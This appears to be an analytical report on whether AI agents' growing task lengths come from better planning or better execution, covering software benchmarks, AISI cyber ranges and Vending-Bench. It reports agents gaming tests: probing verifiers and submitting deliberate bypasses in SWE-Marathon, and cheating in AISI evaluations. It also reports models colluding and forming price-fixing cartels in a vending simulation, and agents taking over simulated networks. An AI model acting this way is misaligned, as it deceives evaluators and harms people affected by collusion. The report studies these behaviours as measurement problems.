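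*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared language models with purpose-built planning programs on problems from an international planning competition. Frontier models produced valid plans, several more than 200 steps long. To check whether the models were relying on familiar puzzles, the researchers replaced all the names with meaningless ones. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original problems but none of the renamed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the underlying puzzle anyway, but on the four types it did not identify, it failed only one to four of the problems it had solved before.

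This is better evidence of progress in planning than any time horizon. The test still involves some execution, because a model that writes a 200-step plan must keep track of the state of the world after each step. The test also leaves out much of what makes planning hard in software projects, where an agent starts without all the facts and has to revise its plan as it learns more.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examined how plans go wrong by testing agents in fully predictable worlds. Agents that chose each action by reasoning about the next step made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. Agents given an explicit search that looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions stayed on a correct path much longer and recovered more consistently. Since the worlds were predictable in both cases, the gain came from how the agents chose their actions.

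In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on choices taken from real agent runs. They found points where two attempts at the same task took different directions and one turned out better, or where an agent abandoned one approach and later succeeded with another. They then showed a model the work up to that point and asked it to choose between the two directions without carrying out either one. The 502 questions come from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software tasks, and from METR's RE-Bench and HCAST tasks.

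The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59.7% of the questions correctly. An answer counted only if the model chose the better direction with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 62% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21% when the answer became clear only after substantial further work. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference to their accuracy.

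These scores probably understate how well the models plan. Pan and colleagues removed questions that several models could answer from the wording of the options alone, and some of the remaining questions may have been impossible to answer correctly without trying both options. The outcome of each attempt also depended partly on how well the agent carried out its choice. Across 11 models, scores on these questions correlated at 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, but at only 0.37 on the software questions alone. So a high success rate on software tasks is a fairly weak predictor of how well a model chooses between directions, although 11 models are too few for a precise estimate.

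Pan and colleagues then improved the agent's choices without changing the agent itself. A small model, Qwen3.6-27B, passed 14.6% of 41 software tasks on its own. It passed 39.0% when its instructions included the right choice at each known decision point, and 33.7% when it received advice from another copy of the model that the researchers had trained to make such choices. Better decisions more than doubled the success rate with no change in the agent's ability to carry them out.

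That result is the best evidence here that planning limits success on software tasks. But the advice came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so it may also have given the agent facts it would otherwise have had to discover. Even with correct advice, the agent still failed 61% of the tasks, which could be due to poor execution, missing knowledge or choices the advice didn't cover.

Studies of failed runs also find many bad decisions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs of 20 to 200 steps and found that most of the mistakes that start a failure are errors of reasoning and planning. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. They judged that going back to an earlier point would have been enough to fix 35 of the runs, but that in 56 the agent would have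 followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

Better execution could still account for most of the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete. As agents make fewer execution errors, bad plans will cause a larger share of their remaining failures, even if their planning has not changed. The causes of current failures therefore indicate what limits agents now, but they don't show why these agents can pass longer tasks than their predecessors could.

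### Swapping plans between models

To separate the two abilities, researchers could have an older and a newer model each write plans for the same tasks, then have each model carry out both sets of plans. Suppose the older model passes 20% of the tasks with its own plans, and the newer one passes 60% with its own. The mixed pairs would reveal where the difference comes from, as in these invented results:

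| Plan | Execution | If execution improved | If planning improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Older model | 20% | 20% |
| Older model | Newer model | 55% | 25% |
| Newer model | Older model | 25% | 55% |
| Newer model | Newer model | 60% | 60% |

If both mixed pairs stayed close to 20%, the newer model's success would depend on having both abilities. Tasks that the older model fails on every attempt would be especially informative. If it began to pass them with the newer model's plans, its own plans would probably have been the obstacle. If it still failed, the cause would more likely be execution or missing knowledge.

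The plans would need to be equally detailed, because a plan that includes finished code already contains much of the execution. Researchers would also have to check that agents follow the plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) finds that an agent may depart from its plan or follow a bad one. In that study, software that held agents to the type of plan they had chosen removed much of the mismatch between their plans and actions, but choosing the right type for each task remained unsolved.

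Fixed plans would also fail to test how well a model revises its plans. To test that, the planning model would have to receive results as the work proceeds and issue new instructions for the other model to carry out. The experimenters could then change a requirement halfway through and record which planner adapts. Pan and colleagues' experiment resembles the third row of the table, in which a weak executor receives better decisions. The second row, in which a strong executor has to follow a weaker model's plans, would test most directly whether horizons have grown without better planning.

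## Testing agents on project-length software

In several newer benchmarks, agents must build or rebuild whole programs that would take an engineer weeks or months. The parts of such a program have to work together, so an agent that can only make isolated repairs should do badly.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects that the task writers estimated would take a human 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve reproducing or extending an existing program or library, often in another programming language. Five involve building a working imitation of a product such as Slack, five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimisation problems.

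The June 2026 paper covers 13 combinations of a model and a scaffold. Each made five attempts at every task, for a total of 1,300, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. In the talk *SWE-Marathon*, Desai put the best rate at 26%. These scores are consistent with the long horizons that METR measured. If the success curve of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4, continued unchanged, the model would have a 33% chance of success on 40-hour tasks and a 12% chance on 400-hour tasks.

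An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This total overstates the length of the work because about 99.5% of the tokens were input, mostly because the scaffold sends the model its instructions and earlier results again at every step. The models wrote only about 150,000 tokens per attempt. The total also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.5's median attempt used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Attempts that used more tokens did not succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by tokens used, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

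### One port from instruction to hidden tests

BioFabric is a Java program of about 70,000 lines that draws networks. One SWE-Marathon task is to rewrite it and a plugin for comparing networks in Rust. The agent starts in an isolated environment with an instruction file and a skeleton that specifies the functions the new program must provide. The instructions define the result and leave the method to the agent. The new program must produce three kinds of output file, each identical to the original's byte for byte.

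The agent must decide which parts to rebuild first and how to represent a network so that everything is output in the right order. Most tasks in the suite include visible tests that the agent can run without limit. Each task has a time limit of two to ten hours, which the agent isn't told.

When the attempt ends, the verifier runs about 560 tests on the finished program, without checking how the agent built it. Roughly 440 compare the new program's results with the original's, about 50 cover analysis functions, and another 50 cover the command line. Held-out cases also compare networks from different species. The attempt passes only if the program passes every test.

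Requiring an attempt to pass every test is very strict. If each test had an independent 99.9% chance of passing, the whole attempt would pass 57% of the time. At 99% per test, it would pass less than 1% of the time. Real tests are not independent, because one mistake can cause many to fail, but a well-designed program with one misplaced byte still scores zero, the same as submitting nothing. The success rate therefore depends on careful execution and checking at least as much as on planning.

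Impossible tasks should account for few of the failures. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues confirmed that a human-written solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also ran a few trial attempts, checked the logs for signs of ambiguous instructions or broken software, and used another agent to search for ways to pass without doing the work.

### Scores since June

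Newer results are higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model card for an open-weight model, reports SWE-Marathon scores of 42% for Kimi K3, 40% for Claude Opus 4.8, 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score may be too low because fallbacks occurred on 35% of its tasks. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a model card from August, reports scores on version 1.1 of the benchmark of 42.5% for GLM-5.3 and 48.8% for the best model in the comparison.

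Better models can't explain the whole increase, because the same model's score also rose. Opus 4.8 scored no more than 30% in the June paper and 40% in Moonshot's test, running in Anthropic's Claude Code both times. Moonshot ran it at maximum reasoning effort on a later version of the tasks, with the machine-learning tasks adjusted for different hardware. Chance may also have played a part, since a score of 30% from 100 attempts has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Z.ai also changed some of the checks after finding that they could reject valid work.

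The June figure is therefore out of date, but the difference between it and the summer scores is a poor measure of how fast models are improving. Neither model card includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which METR tested for its November update.

### MirrorCode and FrontierSWE

In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR. Agents have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code or using the internet. They can run the original program on any input, and they have its documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests and counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's on every test.

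One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers these versions nearly perfect, but they do not count as solutions under its rule.

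Opus 4.7 scored highest at launch, at 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the small programs and uses different limits, so its scores are not directly comparable with the launch scores. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, covers a wider range of technical work. When Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* introduced the original version to developers, agents failed almost all of the tasks, working for an average of 11 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version, whose tasks range from rewriting the version-control program git to training a weather-forecasting model. Each attempt receives a score from 0 to 100%, with credit for partial success.

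| | SWE-Marathon | MirrorCode leaderboard | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 15 programs, each in two languages | 34 |
| Limit per attempt | 2 to 10 hours | 7 days and 10 billion tokens | 20 hours |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Result | Share of attempts that pass | Share of attempts that pass every test | Average score |

The FrontierSWE results on the summer model cards predate the September version. In July, Moonshot listed 86.6 for Fable 5 and 81.2 for Kimi K3, and the highest figure on Z.ai's August card is 88.2. These are "dominance scores", which an evaluation script calculates from the raw scores. Fable 5's 86.6 does not mean that it completed 87% of the tasks, and it can't be compared with an average score on version 2.

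Different time limits also make the benchmarks hard to compare. Opus 4.7's 14-hour run on gotree would have exceeded every limit in SWE-Marathon. An agent could therefore complete a project in one benchmark and run out of time on a similar project in another, even though its ability to plan is the same.

### How specifications and tests reduce planning

An engineer starting a project normally has to find out what the software should do, divide up the work, decide what to build first and judge when it is finished. An agent given a detailed specification and a visible test suite has less of this to do. In MirrorCode, the agent can answer any question about correct behaviour by running the original program, for example to see how a command treats an empty file.

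Visible tests also divide the project into small pieces and show how much work remains. An agent can pick a failing test, change the code until it passes, and move on to the next. This can take thousands of steps but requires little foresight, as long as new changes don't break earlier ones.

Foresight matters more when an early decision limits what can be added later. Suppose an agent building a spreadsheet stores only the current value of each cell. Its program passes the simple tests, but then a test changes one cell and checks whether every formula that uses it has updated, and the agent has to rebuild the core of the program. It could have avoided this by reading the whole specification before choosing a design. One of SWE-Marathon's products is a spreadsheet with linked formulas and shared editing, so the benchmark tests some planning of this kind.

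Epoch AI argues that agents working on MirrorCode have to devise a structure for the whole program, because they don't have the source code and so can't translate it piece by piece. But the programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training and may remember its structure. Memory does not seem to explain most of the results, since agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation in Epoch AI's checks and failed to rebuild others that did. Still, a model that remembers a program's structure has less to plan.

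Desai and colleagues kept some tests visible because agents would otherwise lack the feedback that engineers normally use, and the instructions might have to become too specific to make up for it. Hiding all the tests would therefore not necessarily make an agent plan more, since longer instructions would settle decisions that the tests had guided.

Some of SWE-Marathon's machine-learning tasks leave more decisions to the agent. In one, the agent has to train a small language model that fits into 32 megabytes and predicts unseen text well enough to meet a target. The agent chooses the model's design, training method and file format. If the model misses the target, the agent has to work out what to try next. In another task, the agent has to move a robot-control model to a different programming framework and then make it faster. Speed counts only if the outputs still match, so it makes sense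 to get the port right before optimising it. Success on these tasks is better evidence of planning than success on a port with hundreds of visible tests, but a single success rate for the suite combines both kinds of task.

Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Marathon-Ext* that most coding benchmarks provide an existing codebase and require a local change. In their extension of SWE-Marathon, models have to build whole products, so they must work out how a system should behave as well as write it.

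### Reading transcripts for the cause of failure

A transcript is the log of an agent's commands, their results and any reasoning it wrote down. Finding the cause of a failure starts with ruling out faults in the surrounding software. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed attempts and found that 141 had crashed before the agent did anything. Another 79 had transcripts with too little evidence for a confident judgement, which left 526.

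Wang and colleagues found a less obvious example in November 2026. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a model provider's content filter had shut down the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed a different agent for most of these failures.

The next step is to work backwards from the visible failure to the earliest wrong belief or decision, because a reader who looks only at the end of a transcript will often mistake a consequence for the cause. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the median gap between the earliest error and the visible failure was about two thirds of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs they compared with human labels, the error came before the step that people had marked as decisive.

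Asking whether the plan would have worked if the agent had carried it out perfectly helps separate planning from execution. In the BioFabric task, an agent that never intended to port the plugin would have a bad plan. An agent that ported it but wrote one field in the wrong format would have made an execution error. If a visible test had exposed the wrong field and the agent submitted the program anyway, it would also have failed to correct its error.

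Neither team used exactly this classification of failures, but their categories overlap with it. The percentages from Wang and colleagues show when in the work the original error occurred.

| Cause or origin | Desai and colleagues, 526 failures | Wang and colleagues, 95 failures | Counts mainly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted code does not work | 41.6% | – | Planning or execution |
| Time runs out | 31.4% | – | Planning or execution |
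| Reward hacking | 15.4% | – | Neither |
| Stopping early | 7.6% | 1.1% (finishing or handing over) | Planning or error correction |
| Weak self-checking | 4.0% | 9.5% (checking the work) | Error correction |
| Declaring the task infeasible | No separate category | No separate category | Planning |
| Losing track of state | No separate category | 10.5% (interpreting and recording results) | Execution |
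| Choosing a plan or next action | – | 25.3% | Planning |
| Carrying out an action | – | 35.8% | Mostly execution |

The two largest failure categories in SWE-Marathon, code that doesn't work and running out of time, account for 73% of failures but are weak evidence about planning. Code may not work because the design was wrong or because the agent made a small mistake implementing a good one. An agent may run out of time because it did the work in a bad order, but it could not pace itself properly without knowing whether it had two hours or ten.

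In their summary, Desai and colleagues emphasise agents checking their own work poorly, declaring tasks infeasible and stopping early. Yet poor self-checking was the main cause of only 4% of failures, and stopping early of fewer than 8%. They also found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures. Such signs are almost bound to appear when agents submit work that fails hidden tests, because better checks might have exposed the fault. Since they appear in nearly every failure, they can't explain why one agent fails more than another.

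One agent built an imitation of Slack that passed its tests for storing and sending messages. A second agent then tried to use the program in a browser, as a person would, and could not get past the registration window. The first agent had not checked its work adequately; it could have found this problem by opening the program itself.

When an agent declares a task infeasible, it has usually planned poorly, because it has dismissed an approach that would have worked. Such a declaration is especially hard to justify in SWE-Marathon, where every task has a human-written solution. But in ordinary work an agent may be right to report that a task is impossible, and a benchmark with only solvable tasks can't measure whether agents recognise impossible ones.

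No failure category covers losing track of state, but there are signs of it in the logs. One agent in Terminus 2 made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% among attempts with the least consecutive repetition to 3.2% among those with the most. All 71 scored attempts in which Terminus 2 summarised its earlier work failed, while 8.9% of the rest succeeded. The summaries may have left out details the agent needed. But hard tasks also produce longer attempts, which contain more repetition and need more summarising, so these figures do not establish that losing track caused the failures.

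With the Terminus 2 scaffold, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, but some repetition is useful, such as rerunning a test after changing the code. Clearly wasted calls, such as reading the same file twice or making an edit that changed nothing, made up 6 to 18% of the total, depending on the scaffold.

Wang and colleagues' figures come closer to separating planning from execution. A quarter of the errors arose while an agent was choosing a plan or its next action, and more than a third while it was carrying one out. The table omits errors that arose when the task was set up (13.7%) or when an agent tried to recover from a problem (4.2%). However, the stage at which an error arises does not fully determine its type, because an agent can make a bad decision or invent a fact while carrying out a plan. Most of these runs also involved teams of agents answering questions, so the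 percentages may not apply to software projects.

In 31% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but the error was never fixed.

The causes of failure also differ between agents, which an average over all of them hides. Stopping early accounted for 15% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex, while weak self-checking accounted for 20% of Claude Opus 4.7's in Claude Code. Desai and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and their analysis covers only ten kinds of task and excludes the product imitations, so small differences between categories mean little.

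### How reward hacking changes success rates

A pass obtained by reward hacking is not evidence that the agent could have planned and built the program. However, an agent that cheats is not necessarily bad at planning, because getting around a verifier may take several dependent steps.

Desai and colleagues had a language model help check all 1,300 SWE-Marathon attempts for cheating. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the verifier. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so none counted as a success. The true rates may be higher, because the check could only find cheating that left a trace.

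GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. If the verifier had lacked those defences and accepted every bypass, GPT-5.5's success rate would have been 26 percentage points higher and Opus 4.7's only half a point higher, so a ranking of the two would have depended largely on how often each submitted a bypass.

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 30 pass honestly, 20 pass through cheating and 50 fail. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating attempts count as passes and 30% if they count as failures. Excluding them gives 30 passes in 80 attempts, or 37.5%. That figure would be right only if the agent, working honestly, would have passed the excluded attempts at the same rate as the rest. It is probably too high if agents tend to cheat when they are stuck.

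SWE-Marathon counts every cheating run as a failure, which is the safest way to avoid overstating what an agent has done. But this can understate what the agent could do, because some of those runs might have passed without cheating. How cheating runs are counted also affects time horizons, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on it.

Cheating can also inflate partial scores. In SWE-Marathon, an attempt that the defences catch receives a final score of zero, but it may still pass many individual tests and so have a high partial score. The amount of cheating can also vary with the scaffold. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Terminus 2, compared with 24% in Codex.

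Other benchmarks may be easier to cheat. Desai and colleagues cite an analysis of five major benchmarks for command-line agents, which found that more than 15% of the tasks had verifiers open to reward hacking. A higher success rate on such tasks could reflect better planning, better execution or more cheating, and telling these apart requires reading the transcripts.

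## Counting completed stages in operations and simulations

Some tests record how far an agent gets through a sequence of stages that the designers set in advance, so the number of stages doesn't have to be inferred from how long the work takes people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built the clearest examples, in which an agent tries to take over a simulated computer network from start to finish.

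### The 32-step exercise

AISI calls these simulated networks cyber ranges. Experts build each one from machines, services and deliberate weaknesses, arranged so that the steps form a sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the agent completes on the way to controlling the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but this estimate does not affect the score.

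The first full completions came in April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The Decoder then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts, but a later AISI post gave the figure as 3 of 10.

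That later post, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

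By July the best averages were close to the maximum. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 still finished the range in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
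|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | July | 28.5 | – |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model finishes. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing an attempt, their counts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 completions is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the first completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence.

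### Average progress and full completion

Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 averaged almost the same number of steps, but only Kimi K3 ever finished. An average also doesn't show how many runs finished, which matters a great deal to someone worried about a completed attack. Ten runs could average 28.5 steps if none finished but all got within four steps of the end, or if eight finished and the other two stopped around step 14 or 15.

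Much of the April version of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it finished. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

These figures also allow a rough check of whether errors occur at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model. For 30% of runs to finish 32 equally risky steps, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time. Unfinished runs would then stop after about 12 steps on average, but they actually averaged 18. If Opus 4.6 had faced a constant risk that produced an average of 16 steps, about a fifth of its runs would have finished, but none did. Both differences from the model suggest that many runs stopped at a few especially hard steps, though with so few runs, chance could account for some of this.

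A stage count gives every step equal weight, even though going from 16 steps to 22 may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 22 to 28. The count also shows where a run stopped, but not why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that a run could stall because the model lacks the skill for one particular step or because it cannot sustain planning and execution over a long attack.

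Evaluators could separate these causes by starting an agent at the step where it stalled, with all the earlier steps completed for it. If it still failed, it would probably lack a skill or fact that the step requires. If it succeeded, the original failure more likely came from an earlier problem, such as a poor choice of route or lost information. Zhao used the same kind of restart in experiments with chains of calculations to find out why a model made more errors on longer tasks.

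Comparing the range with shorter tests gives a partial answer. AISI also has a suite of narrow cyber tasks, each testing a particular skill in a self-contained setting. On 70 of these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

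Models with similar scores on separate skills can therefore differ in how well they combine them. The difference may arise because the range demands extra planning or more consistent execution, or because one or two steps require skills the narrow tasks don't cover. AISI treats the comparison as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has so few ranges.

### What a larger token budget changes

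In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so stopping every run at 10 million would have produced no completions. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so even its score may be too low. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. A task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied widely. An agent can therefore have enough tokens for every short task in a suite but run out on the long ones, which makes its time horizon look shorter than it is.

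For the best models on AISI's narrow tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. It also made the growth trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The apparent speed of progress therefore depends partly on how many tokens the evaluator allows each agent to use.

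An agent can use extra tokens to plan, by comparing possible routes before it acts, but it can also use them to check its work or keep trying until something succeeds. AISI found that larger token budgets seem to help most where agents can test their own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming and cyber tasks. In its tests on HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. An agent that completes 32 steps using 80 million tokens has made real progress, but some of that progress may come from persistence rather than planning.

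### What the simulated networks leave out

The ranges have no active defenders and none of the defensive software that companies often install. An agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI gives the agent access to the network at the start and tells it to attack, so the exercise does not test whether it could get in unaided or would attack without being told to.

These omissions make planning less important. An agent that nobody is watching can try one approach after another, and a clumsy attempt only uses up tokens. If defenders were watching, one mistake they noticed could end the operation, so the agent would have to consider the order and risk of its steps beforehand. Mistakes on METR's software tasks have similarly mild consequences.

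AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems on its own once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI expects ranges without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart, and plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. An average of 28.5 out of 32 steps suggests that the current ranges will soon be too easy.

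Cheating can also cause errors. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Stage counts should make some cheating easier to spot, because they show when a run reaches a late step without completing the earlier ones, which a pass/fail score would hide. Someone still has to examine the record of the run to find out how the agent reached that step.

### A simulated year of running a vending machine

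Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests long work without a fixed sequence of steps. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Most of these tasks are simple, but it is hard to do them consistently over a very long run while remembering what is on order and when it should arrive.

Early models often lost track of what they were doing. Wang and colleagues report that runs of the original version could exceed 20 million tokens and that every model tested had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating themselves. None of these failures involves a hard decision. An agent that forgets an order may have had a good plan for its stock, so the test is better at detecting when an agent loses track than when it plans poorly.

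Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Agents must negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial, and handle disruptions. This makes planning more valuable, because an agent that depends on one supplier may need to find another. A model's score is its average over five runs.

An average money score, like an average number of steps, hides variation between runs. A model that ends every run with $4,000 gets the same score as one that makes $5,000 in each of four runs and nothing in the fifth, though only the second is unreliable. The score also depends on commercial skill, so an agent can stay coherent for the whole year and still lose money by setting the wrong prices. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, far more than the models made when version 2 appeared, and attributed part of the gap to weak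 analysis.

In the latest results, from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price for all three and soon undercut it. The $11,182 can't be compared with the $63,000 because the competitors shared the same customers. It also depends on how the rivals behaved, so it measures one model's ability to stay coherent less directly than a solo run would.

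### Whether software horizons predicted these results

AISI's narrow cyber tasks allow the closest comparison with the growth rate on software tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 on its narrow tasks, and every 4.2 months on METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the cyber trend. AISI does not calculate time horizons from its cyber ranges because it has only two, and the average number of steps completed can't keep doubling when the maximum is 32.

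Several models ranked in the same order on The Last Ones as they did by software horizon. Opus 4.6 had a longer horizon than Opus 4.5 and got further through the range, and Mythos Preview surpassed both. Horizons were less accurate for predicting how often a model would finish. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4, Opus 4.6 should have had a 43% chance of completing a 20-hour task. If the attempts were independent, a model with that chance would fail ten times in a row less than 1% of the time.

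But repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way, so The Last Ones may be a task that Opus 4.6 always fails. Results from this one range are too little evidence that the model's software horizon was wrong. Mythos Preview's software horizon was too long for METR to measure precisely, but a horizon of about 20 hours would give it an even chance of finishing the range, which is consistent with its 3 and 6 completions out of 10.

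Results on long single tasks were no better at predicting results on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's narrow tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, using at most 2.5 million tokens each. Even its newer version, with 40 times the token budget, finished the range only 6 times in 10. The range is longer than any of those tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, but some of the drop probably comes from having to link many different skills in one run.

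Kimi K3 is the clearest case of strong software results not extending to another kind of long task. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 11.5 fewer steps than the most cyber-capable US models. CAISI's summary does not name those models, so they may not be the ones Moonshot compared. The range also tests cyber skill as well as planning. Still, a model can evidently do well on week-long software projects without being among the best at other kinds of long task.

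Fable 5 may be an example of the same problem on Vending-Bench. It had scored higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierSWE, but Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company, reports that the model underperformed in the vending business. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, which takes some coordination over time, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that it lost track of what it was doing.

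## Comparing test results with delegated work

When people delegate real work to an agent, they choose the task, step in if it goes wrong and decide whether the result is good enough. OpenAI and Google have published data on how agents perform in the companies' own research. At both, agents are reliable only on tasks much shorter than METR's time horizons would suggest.

### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

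In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that coding agents' success rates on tasks given to them by OpenAI researchers generally rose between January and July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks cover much more than running experiments.

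OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, used an updated method, so its figures don't continue the September series. They count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two task lengths, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows apply METR's formula to those results.

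| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The calculation treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit two points, so the fit doesn't test whether the formula suits this kind of work. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks used.

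Even so, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling every five months, close to the 131-day doubling time METR found for models released since 2023. The 80% horizon barely changed, because the slope of the curve fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Someone could therefore use the same four percentages to argue either that progress inside OpenAI matches METR's trend or that it has almost stalled.

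### Differences between kinds of work

Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

Monitoring can take a person a long time without requiring many decisions. An agent may only have to read each new set of measurements and report anything unusual, and later work need not depend on earlier work. Serving code has to work with the rest of a large system, and a change that makes one part faster can break another. The difference is consistent with agents struggling when stages depend on each other, though serving code may also require rarer knowledge.

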